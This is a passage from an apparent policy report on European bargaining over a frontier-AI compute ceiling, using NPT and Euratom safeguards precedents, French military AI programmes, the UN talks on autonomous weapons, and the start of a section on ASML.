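These terms did not make the treaty popular in Bonn. In November 1967 an American diplomat wrote that not one of the 50 or 60 top German politicians and officials supported it, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. Kiesinger's coalition could not agree to sign. West Germany signed on 28 November 1969, two months after the election that made Brandt chancellor, and attached a note and a declaration setting out its conditions. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and its allies, so the concessions cannot fully explain why West Germany signed, but they probably made the treaty easier to defend to its critics.

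The bargaining continued after signing. The European Commission had advised Euratom's members not to ratify until they had satisfactory terms from the IAEA, and American officials accepted such a delay as long as the Europeans avoided formal reservations. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA in April 1973. West Germany ratified the NPT on 2 May 1975, according to IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). The agreement with the IAEA took effect in February 1977. The delay did West Germany little harm, partly because the United States had an agreement to supply Euratom with nuclear fuel until 1995.

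### How the two inspectorates share the work

The agreement, known as INFCIRC/193, has eight European parties: Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Euratom itself, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973). For a fuel plant in Germany, it works roughly as follows:

1. The operator sends the European Commission, which runs Euratom's inspectorate, a description of the plant and regular reports on the nuclear material it receives, ships and holds.
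2. The Commission checks the reports and passes them to the IAEA.
3. The two bodies agree on the points in the plant where inspectors will take measurements and on how much inspection each will do.
4. Euratom inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material. IAEA inspectors join some of these visits, watch the work and take measurements of their own.
5. The inspectors compare the records with what they find.
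6. The IAEA reaches its own conclusion. If it cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, its board can report the case to the UN Security Council.

The comparison in the fifth step is simple arithmetic:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If inspectors find 119.5 kg, they must decide whether measurement error explains the missing half kilogram.

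France was not a party to the other Euratom members' agreement with the IAEA because it was outside the NPT, which would not have required it to accept inspections anyway. In 1967 the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, insisted that Euratom could not negotiate with the IAEA without France, but France later let the Commission negotiate for the other members. In 1978 France signed a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, which took effect in 1981. The IAEA may inspect only the material that France offers, and does not have to inspect all of it. Euratom still checks civil material in France, but not material meant for defence, so only Euratom inspection is compulsory at a French civil plant, while a German plant must accept inspection by both bodies.

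### The same terms in an AI agreement

The table translates the main nuclear terms into terms that Europe could request in exchange for accepting a limit on frontier AI.

| Nuclear term | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conference after 25 years | A sunset clause, under which the limit ends unless the parties renew it | The United States or China could also let it end |
| Right to civil nuclear technology | Guaranteed access to models built elsewhere, and freedom to train below the ceiling | The supplier could withdraw access |
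| Measurement at fixed points | Inspectors see chip counts and computing logs, but not model weights, data or code | Testing for dangerous abilities requires access to the model |
| Succession by a European federation | A joint European laboratory could inherit France's place in an upper tier | France would have to give up control |
| Euratom inspection, verified by the IAEA | EU inspectors check European data centres, and international inspectors verify their work | Rivals may call it self-inspection |
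| Voluntary inspection of American and British civil plants | The leading states open some of their own data centres | They would choose which ones |

A sunset clause for AI would need a much shorter term than 25 years, because a fixed ceiling becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Europe should also consider what happens if the parties cannot agree on renewal. Any large party could end the limit by refusing to renew it if it expires automatically, but if a majority can extend it, as in the NPT, Europe could be bound permanently against its will.

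The Euratom principle of tracking nuclear material would suit a compute ceiling well. Inspectors could work out how much compute Mistral had used without seeing its training data or methods, which are probably the secrets it most wants to keep. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would be more intrusive, because someone would have to test the model itself.

European inspectors would be particularly useful if France were in the upper tier and Germany in the lower. Investors might then prefer France to Germany, much as Gaja feared they would prefer French nuclear plants to Italian ones. Having the same inspectors cover Mistral too would reduce France's advantage, but could not remove it if French companies were allowed to train larger models than German ones.

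Euratom's inspectorate had operated for years before the NPT, and the United States already relied on it to check American-supplied nuclear fuel. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models under the AI Act, but it has no comparable record of inspecting data centres. The EU would have a stronger case for verifying its own sites if it started counting chips and auditing computing logs before negotiations began.

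### Where the comparison fails

West Germany renounced nuclear weapons of its own but still relied on American nuclear protection. The United States kept so many nuclear weapons on German soil that its ambassador, George McGhee, called West Germany the third largest nuclear power in the world. But German officials worried that NATO members could leave the alliance from 1969, while the NPT would last 25 years. They asked for a solemn presidential declaration that American forces would remain ready to defend Europe. The State Department offered only to reaffirm the North Atlantic Treaty, but agreed that a fundamental change in NATO's guarantee would justify leaving the NPT.

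Europe could similarly ask to tie its restraint on AI to access to American models, with a right to resume training if the United States withdrew them. That right would lose value over time as researchers left and chips aged. Europe would also need the models to be available every day for the factories that relied on them, while American missiles could protect a German factory that never used them.

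West Germany had more bargaining power than Europe might have over AI. American officials thought that the Soviet Union had first seen the treaty mainly as a way to control West Germany, so Moscow would have valued a treaty without West Germany much less. Washington also needed West Germany as an ally. In an AI negotiation, the United States and China would mostly fear each other. They would want Europe to join, but could offer less in return because they could restrict Europe's chip supply.

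Another difference is that West Germany gave up no civilian product when it renounced the bomb, whereas a ceiling could stop Mistral from training the better models its customers want. Guaranteed access to American models would help those customers but not Mistral, whose investors and staff would bear much of the loss. A European government would probably need to offer them compensation, or a ceiling high enough for the company to stay viable.

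Finally, Euratom's accounting would not work for software. Inspectors can detect the theft of a kilogram of plutonium because the plant has a kilogram less, but someone can steal a model by copying it and leave the original in place. At one byte per parameter, Mistral's Large 4 would take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could count chips, but the logs of computing time would have to be very accurate. A full large gigafactory could reach the limit that Scher and colleagues propose with about 0.3% of its computing time over 90 days, so an error of that size in the logs could hide a training run that reached the limit. With good records, European inspectors could help enforce a ceiling on new training, but they could never certify that nobody had kept a copy of a banned model.

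## French military AI

Euratom inspects France's civil nuclear material but not the material France holds for defence, and France would probably demand a similar exemption for military computers under an AI agreement. The armed forces have a classified AI supercomputer, and the designers of France's nuclear weapons use another large computer that could also train AI models. Most of the military AI France has announced needs only models well below the frontier, but cyber operations are an important exception.

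### The ministry's AI agency

The armed forces ministry founded its AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024 to coordinate projects that the services had been running separately. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, previously worked at Google DeepMind. The record of his January 2025 hearing before the National Assembly's defence committee, *Compte rendu n° 35* (Assemblée nationale, 2025), gives a staff of 105 and a target of 300 experts in 2026. AMIAD's main site is at Bruz in Brittany, and it has a research centre at Palaiseau, near Paris.

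AMIAD works on ordinary office software, tools that help officers plan and run operations, and systems inside weapons such as missiles and aircraft. By the time of the hearing it had delivered a chatbot for the ministry, and the army had demonstrated an anti-drone cannon with AI-assisted aiming.

The committee's chairman put the ministry's planned AI spending at more than €2 billion by 2030, while Rondepierre mentioned €1.8 billion. AMIAD controls only part of it, because the arms procurement agency, the DGA, still runs many of the programmes. Spread over 2024 to 2030, €2 billion is less than €300 million a year for everything from chatbots to missiles, whereas Mistral raised €3 billion in one funding round. The ministry is therefore not paying for a frontier model of its own. Rondepierre told the deputies that France does not operate on the same scale as the United States or China, but he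 thought his resources were sufficient for his mission.

### The Asgard supercomputer

In October 2024 the DGA ordered a classified AI supercomputer from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange for Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris, according to DefenseMirror's *French DGA to Set Up Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputer* (2024). The ministry calls the machine, Asgard, Europe's most powerful classified AI system. It is meant to train and run models that cannot leave a secure environment, as Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* explains.

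A classified computer can lead Europe and still be small by commercial standards. Before Asgard arrived, Rondepierre said that retraining a single large language model for defence would occupy the ministry's entire computer. Even a cluster of 1,000 H100s, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for Mistral, would need about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

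Asgard would almost certainly exceed Scher and colleagues' inspection threshold of 16 H100s, so France would have to admit foreign inspectors to a hardened military site even if it trained only small models there.

### Mistral and Helsing

AMIAD signed a first protocol with Mistral in March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December, and the ministry announced it on 8 January 2026. The agreement covers the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). Mistral will adapt its models to military data and run them on French infrastructure.

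The French defence ministry has not disclosed the value of its agreement with Mistral AI. Possible uses include transcription, translation and document analysis, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*. Thierry (2026) reported in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* that by October the partnership extended to drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and working on Pendragon, an experimental robotic unit.

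Few of these tasks obviously require the best model. Before the agreement, the ministry had built an internal platform, GenIAl, on open-weight models that it regularly replaced. LeMagIT reports that GenIAl passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. The ministry could keep using its existing models under a ceiling on training.

Losing Mistral would still hurt the ministry. Rondepierre said he did not want to turn the company into a defence contractor, because that would distract it from its main business. The armed forces therefore benefit from research that civilian customers and investors largely pay for. A ceiling that ruined Mistral's civilian business could deprive the armed forces of their supplier, even if every military model was small enough to be legal.

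Mistral also has a partnership with Helsing, a Munich company that makes drones and military software. In February 2025 the two companies announced plans to develop vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and output a machine's next action. The partnership gives Germany a military interest in Mistral as well as an industrial one.

European governments may be less willing to share a command system, perhaps because they do not want to depend on France, just as France does not want to depend on the United States. Arcadia, a French programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, has for now failed to win EU funding because evaluators considered it too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

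### The programming law and its revision

France's military programming law sets defence spending for 2024 to 2030. The August 2026 revision, Assemblée nationale et Sénat's *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), raises the total by €36 billion to about €436 billion. The €2 billion for AI is less than half a percent of that.

The law lists fourteen areas for extra spending, including nuclear deterrence, munitions and drones. AI is not a separate area, although some of it falls under operational innovation. By 2030 the armed forces should have AI on all their networks and their first robotic units from Pendragon, and by 2035 they should have a renewed Asgard. These goals are to put AI into service and do not include a French frontier model.

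In April 2026 a deputy proposed reserving €500 million of the €2 billion for AI that supports commanders, but the Assembly rejected the amendment (Cormier-Bouligeon, *Amendement N° 731 (Rect)*, 2026). The DGA is rewriting its contracts so that new equipment can use software from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

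### Which uses would survive a compute ceiling

The table applies the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP from the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Use | French example | Model required | Effect of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and signal analysis | Satellite and hyperspectral images | Small and specialised | Very little |
| Drones and robots | Pendragon, Helsing's joint work with Mistral | Small enough to run on board | Little, but training may need foreign approval |
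| Command support | Arcadia | Large and general, adapted to military data | Existing models stay but gradually age |
| Cyber operations | Tools for the cyber command | The strongest available | Severe if others keep better models |

Training an image model with a billion parameters on a trillion small pieces of images takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is well under the ceiling and low enough to need no advance approval.

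Drones need more autonomy because both sides in Ukraine jam radio links almost constantly, as Rondepierre noted. A drone can carry only a small computer, which limits the size of its model. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the ceiling but above the draft's threshold for advance approval. France would therefore need American and Chinese permission to train a model for its own drones, and it would surely refuse to accept that requirement. For drones, a higher approval threshold would matter more to the French armed forces than a higher ceiling. French policy on autonomous weapons also limits what such a drone may do.

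Command support benefits more from a large general model, because officers may ask it to combine intelligence reports, maps and supply records. France could continue to adapt the models it has. Training Mistral's Large 4 on ten billion tokens of military documents would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, far less than the draft's limit of 10²³ for further training. But that model would become outdated, and so would smaller ones, because developers often train small models on a large model's answers.

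Cyber operations are the hardest case because the strongest American models, such as Mythos and Astra, appear to be well ahead of Mistral's. The 2026 law says that France is acquiring a "cyberdeterrence" capability, including offensive operations, against states that repeatedly attack it. The law also favours sovereign tools. Even if Washington allowed France to use American models, their use might be limited to defence, as it is for Mythos at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

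France could try to compensate by training a weaker model intensively on cyber tasks, but the limit on further training would restrict that too. Rondepierre declined to describe AMIAD's cyber work in public, so it is hard to judge how much France relies on large models today.

### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

France exploded its last nuclear device in January 1996. It still has to know that ageing warheads will work, and it has to design their replacements. The CEA's military division does this through a programme called Simulation, which works roughly as follows:

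1. Physicists write equations for each stage of the explosion, from the chemical explosive that compresses the nuclear material to the fusion reactions.
2. Supercomputers at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, use the equations to calculate how a whole weapon would behave.
3. Experiments check parts of the calculation. The Epure facility in Burgundy takes X-ray images of materials as explosives compress them, and the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux heats tiny targets to the extreme conditions inside a weapon.
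4. The physicists compare the calculations with these experiments and with measurements from past nuclear tests, then correct the equations.

The first French warhead certified this way entered service in 2009, though its designers had tested the underlying concept during the final test series.

The computers used for these calculations increasingly resemble those used for AI. The Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists a section of the CEA's EXA1 machine that uses Nvidia's GH200, a chip combining an ordinary processor with a graphics processor similar to the H100. The listing implies that this section has about 2,700 of these chips. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 days, so inspectors enforcing that ceiling could not ignore the machine. France's weapons designers now rely on American chips, although Washington refused to sell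 them American computers six decades ago.

Computing logs could reveal military secrets even if they left out the contents of the calculations. A sudden increase in large simulations might suggest a new warhead or a fault in an old one, and France is now adding to its arsenal. An AI treaty that opened the computers running these simulations to inspectors would require more of France than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

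### Exempt sites, chip rules and managed access

The simplest solution is to exempt a few named sites. But a state could use an exempt site for a forbidden training run. Limiting the number of chips there would help only if the ceiling was high. To keep a site from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, the limit would have to be about 80 H100s:

10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 80

That is far too few for EXA1. But under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, EXA1's 2,700 chips would need almost three years to reach it, and the exemption would carry much less risk. France therefore has a military reason to prefer a high ceiling, in addition to its interest in Mistral.

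Negotiators could instead restrict only AI chips and leave other processors alone. Weapons simulation mostly needs 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training uses 16 bits or fewer. Some of Nvidia's newest chips, such as the B300, are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than their predecessors, so the markets for simulation and AI chips may be separating. But the GH200 chips in EXA1 are good at both, so France would have to replace them or get an exception. Ordinary processors can also train AI. Japanese researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on Fugaku, a supercomputer with no graphics processors, and the run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula.

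The Chemical Weapons Convention, which France has joined, already allows managed access, in which inspectors visit a site while the host protects its secrets. The host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. That works when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but it would defeat the purpose of inspecting computing. Inspectors would need some way to tell a weapons simulation from a training run without seeing either, perhaps from power use or from data traffic between chips. Such methods are unproven, and a state could try to cheat by making one kind of work look like the other.

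Exempting the deterrent's computers, with a limit on chips, is probably the most realistic of the three options, because France could accept it without revealing how it uses the computers. It would suit a treaty with a high ceiling, but not one as strict as the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### Why France avoids American military AI

The 2026 law calls cooperation with allies, "including the United States", indispensable, but says it must not make France dependent on others for the use, maintenance, development or export of its equipment. In 2018, for example, the United States held up a French sale of Scalp cruise missiles to Egypt because they contained an American part. The law also requires research on military AI to use French and European technology, and it plans a French data-processing system to end reliance on foreign software. It does not name the foreign supplier, but France's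 domestic intelligence service has used software from the American company Palantir since 2016.

When the ministry chose Mistral, it said the company would guarantee sovereign control of the tools, according to Clubic's *Le Français Mistral AI signe un accord majeur et historique* (2026). Another of Rondepierre's reasons for building skills inside the ministry was that open models might one day stop being available. He especially wanted the state to have its own capacity for AI related to nuclear deterrence.

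The ministry has designated defence AI an essential security interest and wants full control of it from design to deployment, according to a statement reproduced in AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*. Under EU law, a member state may withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. France could use that right to refuse the Commission's inspectors, but the right would not release France from an international treaty it had ratified.

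France applies its preference for independence less strictly to hardware. An American company helped build Asgard, and Rondepierre said the ministry had to buy Nvidia's processors because of the company's near-monopoly. The law calls for French or European solutions only "whenever possible". France seems to accept American components if it controls the finished system, as it did when it took American advice on its missiles in the 1970s.

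### Whether defence rules out restraint

At the 2025 hearing, Bernard Chaix, a right-wing deputy, said that France had to enter the AI race or risk being unable to defend its most vital interests. A deputy from the far-right National Rally complained that European rules held France back while the United States and China advanced without restraint. Rondepierre replied that he believed EU law left defence to member states, but agreed that France had to study what its adversaries might do. He expected some of them to use AI without the ethical doubts France might have.

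Rondepierre also doubted that AI needed much more regulation. He argued that AI differs from nuclear technology because anyone can run a powerful model on an ordinary computer, so any new rules should cover how AI is used. This is a good argument against relying on control of finished models, but it is weaker against a ceiling on training because large clusters of chips are easier to find than a program on a laptop.

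Little of French military AI is at the frontier, which also weakens the case that defence makes restraint impossible. The ministry plans to spend modestly, runs its office tools on open models and has to fit its drone software onto small computers. A ceiling that also bound Russia and China could make French forces safer, since France is unlikely to win an unrestricted race. If France stopped alone, or if a tiered regime let China continue, French cyber forces would fall further behind, and French commanders might eventually fall behind too.

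French commanders would also have to believe that the other parties were complying. Russia and China would demand exemptions for their weapons laboratories like the one France wanted for the CEA, and their exempt sites could be much larger. France might therefore do better to accept a low limit on chips at its exempt sites in exchange for the same limit at Russian and Chinese ones.

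## French and European diplomacy on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. France has said since 2013 that it does not intend to acquire such weapons, and it started the UN talks on limiting them, which have produced no treaty after 13 years. The talks show how European governments behave when others ask them to give up a military technology before they have built it. In 2022 France and six other European governments proposed a partial ban, but they defined the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban would probably not affect French weapons programmes.

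### From the first talks to the two-tier proposal

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. France introduced the subject there in November 2013, according to The Conversation's *Systèmes d’armes létales autonomes*, and chaired the first meeting of experts in May 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records two further informal meetings before the members set up a formal group of government experts.

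The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Yann Hwang, the French disarmament ambassador, saw this as an advantage. He said in 20 Minutes' *Les robots tueurs au cœur de tractations diplomatiques à Genève* that an agreement reached there would include all the main military powers, and that everyone would have accepted its constraints. He contrasted states that wanted a preventive ban on ethical grounds with those, like France, that thought the risks were real but manageable.

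In 2017 France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration on autonomous weapons. States would affirm that humans should make the ultimate decisions about lethal force and keep sufficient control over the weapons they use. A code of conduct could follow. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile went further and proposed negotiating a legally binding treaty.

The CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, none of which prohibits a weapon. The members agreed that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. They also agreed that measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.

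France went further in July 2022, when it submitted a "two-tier" proposal with Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. States would commit not to develop, acquire or use lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They could keep all other weapons with autonomous functions, but would have to regulate them by preserving appropriate human control, keeping people accountable and reducing risks, for example through testing, training and limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. The seven governments left open whether these rules would become a treaty.

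### Where France draws the line

How much the ban would prohibit depends on what counts as "completely outside human control". In January 2020 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, asked her ministry's Defence Ethics Committee for advice. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of weapon.

A fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules, particularly about what to attack, beyond the limits its users set. It can then act without a commander having assessed the situation. A partially autonomous weapon can also identify and attack a target, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned it that task in a limited area and for a limited time. It must have technical safeguards against failure and misuse.

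The committee advised France not to use, make or export fully autonomous weapons. According to ActuIA, the ministry responded that it condemned any wish to do so. But the committee insisted that no future ban, in French or international law, should extend to partially autonomous weapons. It also wanted research to continue, partly so that France could defend itself against an enemy's autonomous weapons.

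A loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles with an explosive charge until it finds a target, shows how the distinction works. Suppose a French commander wants to destroy an air-defence radar somewhere in an area of 100 square kilometres:

1. The commander decides that an attack is justified and sets the limits, which are one type of radar, that area and the next 30 minutes.
2. The crew launches the munition, which compares the signals it picks up with the stored signature of that radar.
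3. When it finds a match, it dives and explodes. Nobody approves the strike.
4. If it finds no match within 30 minutes, it disarms itself.

This munition is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because it selects and attacks a target after activation. The French committee would call it only partially autonomous, because a commander assessed the situation and set limits that the munition cannot change. The committee held that the distinction could not rest on proper use alone, so the limits must be built into the munition. If the software could extend the search area or add trucks to the list of targets without approval, the weapon would be fully autonomous.

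The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. In Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, warned that a radar-hunting munition, for example, might strike a radar on a structure that civilians also use. The table applies both approaches to three versions of this munition.

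| Version of the munition | French committee | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks one type of radar within fixed limits | Partially autonomous, so permitted with safeguards | Restricted |
| Attacks people it classifies as fighters, within fixed limits | Partially autonomous, so permitted with safeguards | Banned |
| Can change its own area or targets without approval | Fully autonomous, so refused | Probably banned as unpredictable |

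The French committee judges an autonomous weapon by who sets the limits of its mission, whereas the ICRC also considers what the weapon attacks. Gisel pointed out that a fighter may surrender or be wounded between a munition's launch and its strike, in which case the law protects him. The French committee would require the munition's users to respect that law, but would not ban the munition in advance.

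France gave up little with its promise because it defined fully autonomous weapons narrowly. The committee itself noted that the weapons France rejects "do not yet exist", and that some experts consider a machine that rewrites its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed it to do so. Two members of the French parliament, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, had used a broader definition in 2020, which covered any weapon that chooses and engages a target without human intervention in a changing environment. That definition would probably include the radar-hunting munition.

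French doctrine has since become more permissive, according to Entrevue's *Comment la France veut réguler l’intelligence artificielle militaire sans freiner ses armées*. France used to insist that an operator always take part in the decision to fire, and now prefers "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control. A senior officer from AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, presented the approach on 12 November 2026, four days before a major CCW conference. It could allow more automation against enemy drones, which may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since the ethics committee had already accepted in 2021 that a commander could assign an attack to a machine. But it suggests that France interprets human control according to what its forces need.

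### How Europeans have voted

The European Parliament called for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons in September 2018, by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions. Parliament cannot direct the member states' foreign policy, but it shares control of EU spending. Since 2021, EU law has barred the European Defence Fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. The law makes an exception for defensive countermeasures, which the armed forces want.

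Austria has led the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023, Austria and 43 other states introduced the first UN resolution on the subject, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | Main request |
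|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report from the UN secretary-general |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of draft elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Due after the committee vote | Negotiation of rules |

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the full Assembly's results for 2023 and 2024, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the full Assembly's result for 2025. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published the committee results for 2024 in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and those for 2025 in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

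These majorities are weak evidence of how much the supporters would give up. In the 2023 committee vote, the United Nations recorded no EU member voting against or abstaining. Germany voted in favour, but the resolution committed nobody to a limit, and even the United States, which opposed a treaty, voted for it. A year later, several EU members near Russia, including Poland and the Baltic states, abstained. In October 2026, when the resolution called for negotiations, the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

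Europe's divisions are clearer in what governments have asked for outside the Assembly. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed 40 countries that wanted new international law, including Austria, Croatia, Malta and Spain but not France or Germany. Hungary and three other states joined a statement in November 2025 declaring the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, which brought the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states had taken that position by August 2026.

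Austria, Ireland and Malta, which have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, would be natural supporters of an AI limit that applied equally to every country. The states nearest Russia would probably be harder to persuade. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the Russian threat. A European government may therefore abandon a promise of AI restraint if it no longer feels safe.

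### The Review Conference of November 2026

UN secretary-general António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last realistic chance to start negotiating one close to that schedule. The experts had adopted their final report by consensus in September, and Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing treaty negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* reported that 95 of the 128 parties supported a treaty.

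Russia's objection on the first day to the presence of observers, including the EU, forced delegates into informal sessions. The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding text. After talks that ran through Friday night, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Some states had refused the word "negotiate", conference president Julien Thöni said in Boursorama's *Accord à la conférence de l'ONU vers un possible encadrement international*. Experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

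Accounts of the French position conflict. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that in October France joined 49 other countries in calling human control over the use of force "urgent". Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported that France sought support during the Geneva talks for a mix of binding and non-binding rules. But Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, listed France, Germany and Britain among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement.

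Both accounts could be partly right. France might accept a legal ban on fully autonomous weapons if the rules for all other weapons remained voluntary, and a reporter could describe that as either support for a compromise or opposition to the treaty that most states wanted. In any case, France did not join the seven countries proposing immediate treaty negotiations, although three of its EU partners did. Entrevue also reports that France wants to avoid constraints that its main strategic rivals would not apply.

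### Did France move others towards limits?

The French record suggests that France supports banning weapons it does not intend to build, protects capabilities its forces need, and prefers to negotiate where the major powers are present. Under consensus rules, France also has the same formal veto as the United States and Russia, so it ranks higher than it would under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues.

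A more generous reading is that France brought governments towards limits they would otherwise have refused. It put the subject on the UN's agenda, and went from backing a political declaration in 2017 to proposing a prohibition in 2022. It also helped to bring Spain, which had called for new law, together with more cautious governments. Thöni says that the next two years of talks must settle which weapons to ban and which only to regulate, much the same division as in the French proposal. France cannot take all the credit for this division, because the ICRC had recommended a combination of bans and restrictions in 2021.

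France probably helped make a partial ban respectable among European military powers. There is much less evidence that it influenced the governments whose participation was the reason for using the CCW. Russia still blocked a treaty mandate, and the United States voted for a mild resolution but later voted against a stronger one. The insistence on consensus gave both countries a veto over the majority. When France presided over the previous Review Conference, in 2021, members could agree only to ten days of further talks.

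France has previously given up weapons without waiting for the major powers to do the same. It joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, although it possessed both and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Governments negotiated both treaties outside the CCW.

The cluster munitions treaty allowed France to keep a newer weapon. Bonus, an artillery shell that France developed with Sweden, releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles with their own sensors and fire at what they find. The treaty exempts such weapons if they carry fewer than ten submunitions and meet conditions on weight, targeting and self-destruction. France could give up older cluster munitions more easily because it had something better. It has no substitute for Mistral's next model, so a coalition that asked France to stop frontier AI development first would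 be asking for a greater sacrifice.

### Why frontier AI is a harder case

Only armed forces need munitions that choose their own targets, but banks, factories and ministries all buy large language models. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would deny French commanders a weapon they might want in future, whereas a compute ceiling would also hurt Mistral's customers and investors. Governments recognised this difference in 2019, when they agreed to protect peaceful uses of autonomous technology.

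French politicians also worried that rules on weapons would spread to AI in general. De Ganay and Gouttefarde wanted to keep the debate on autonomous weapons from hindering defence AI as a whole, according to Theatrum Belli's *Les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2020). SD Québec's *Mission d’information parlementaire sur les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes (SALA)* (2020) quotes their warning that France and Europe would risk strategic decline if they stayed out of the AI revolution. Those who shared that view could support a narrow weapons ban because it left the underlying technology unrestricted.

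A limit on training compute might be more acceptable, however, because it is easier to verify. An inspector who examines a loitering munition cannot easily tell whether it will need human approval to strike, because its owner can change the software afterwards. The data centres needed for large training runs are much harder to hide, and inspectors can count the chips inside. France's fear that rivals would ignore a limit is therefore a stronger objection to a rule on autonomous weapons than to a well-inspected limit on compute.

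If France applied its two-tier approach to frontier AI, it would probably propose banning systems that operate outside human control and regulating the rest. France has already signed the Paris Call, in which developers promise to keep the means to shut their models down. Mistral could accept such a ban without changing its plans, because it does not intend to build a model it cannot control. But people who fear losing control of AI mostly expect it to happen by accident, and a ban that covered only deliberately uncontrollable systems would do little to prevent this. A stricter ban would have to stop some training runs that their developers believed were safe.

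## ASML and the supply of chip-making machines

ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, is the only seller of machines for EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Every maker of the most advanced AI chips depends on these machines, and inspectors could count the AI chips in a data centre. ASML looks like Europe's best asset in any negotiation over frontier AI, because no European laboratory is nearly as hard to replace. But since 2019 the US government has had at least as much influence as the Dutch government over where ASML may sell.

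### How an EUV machine works

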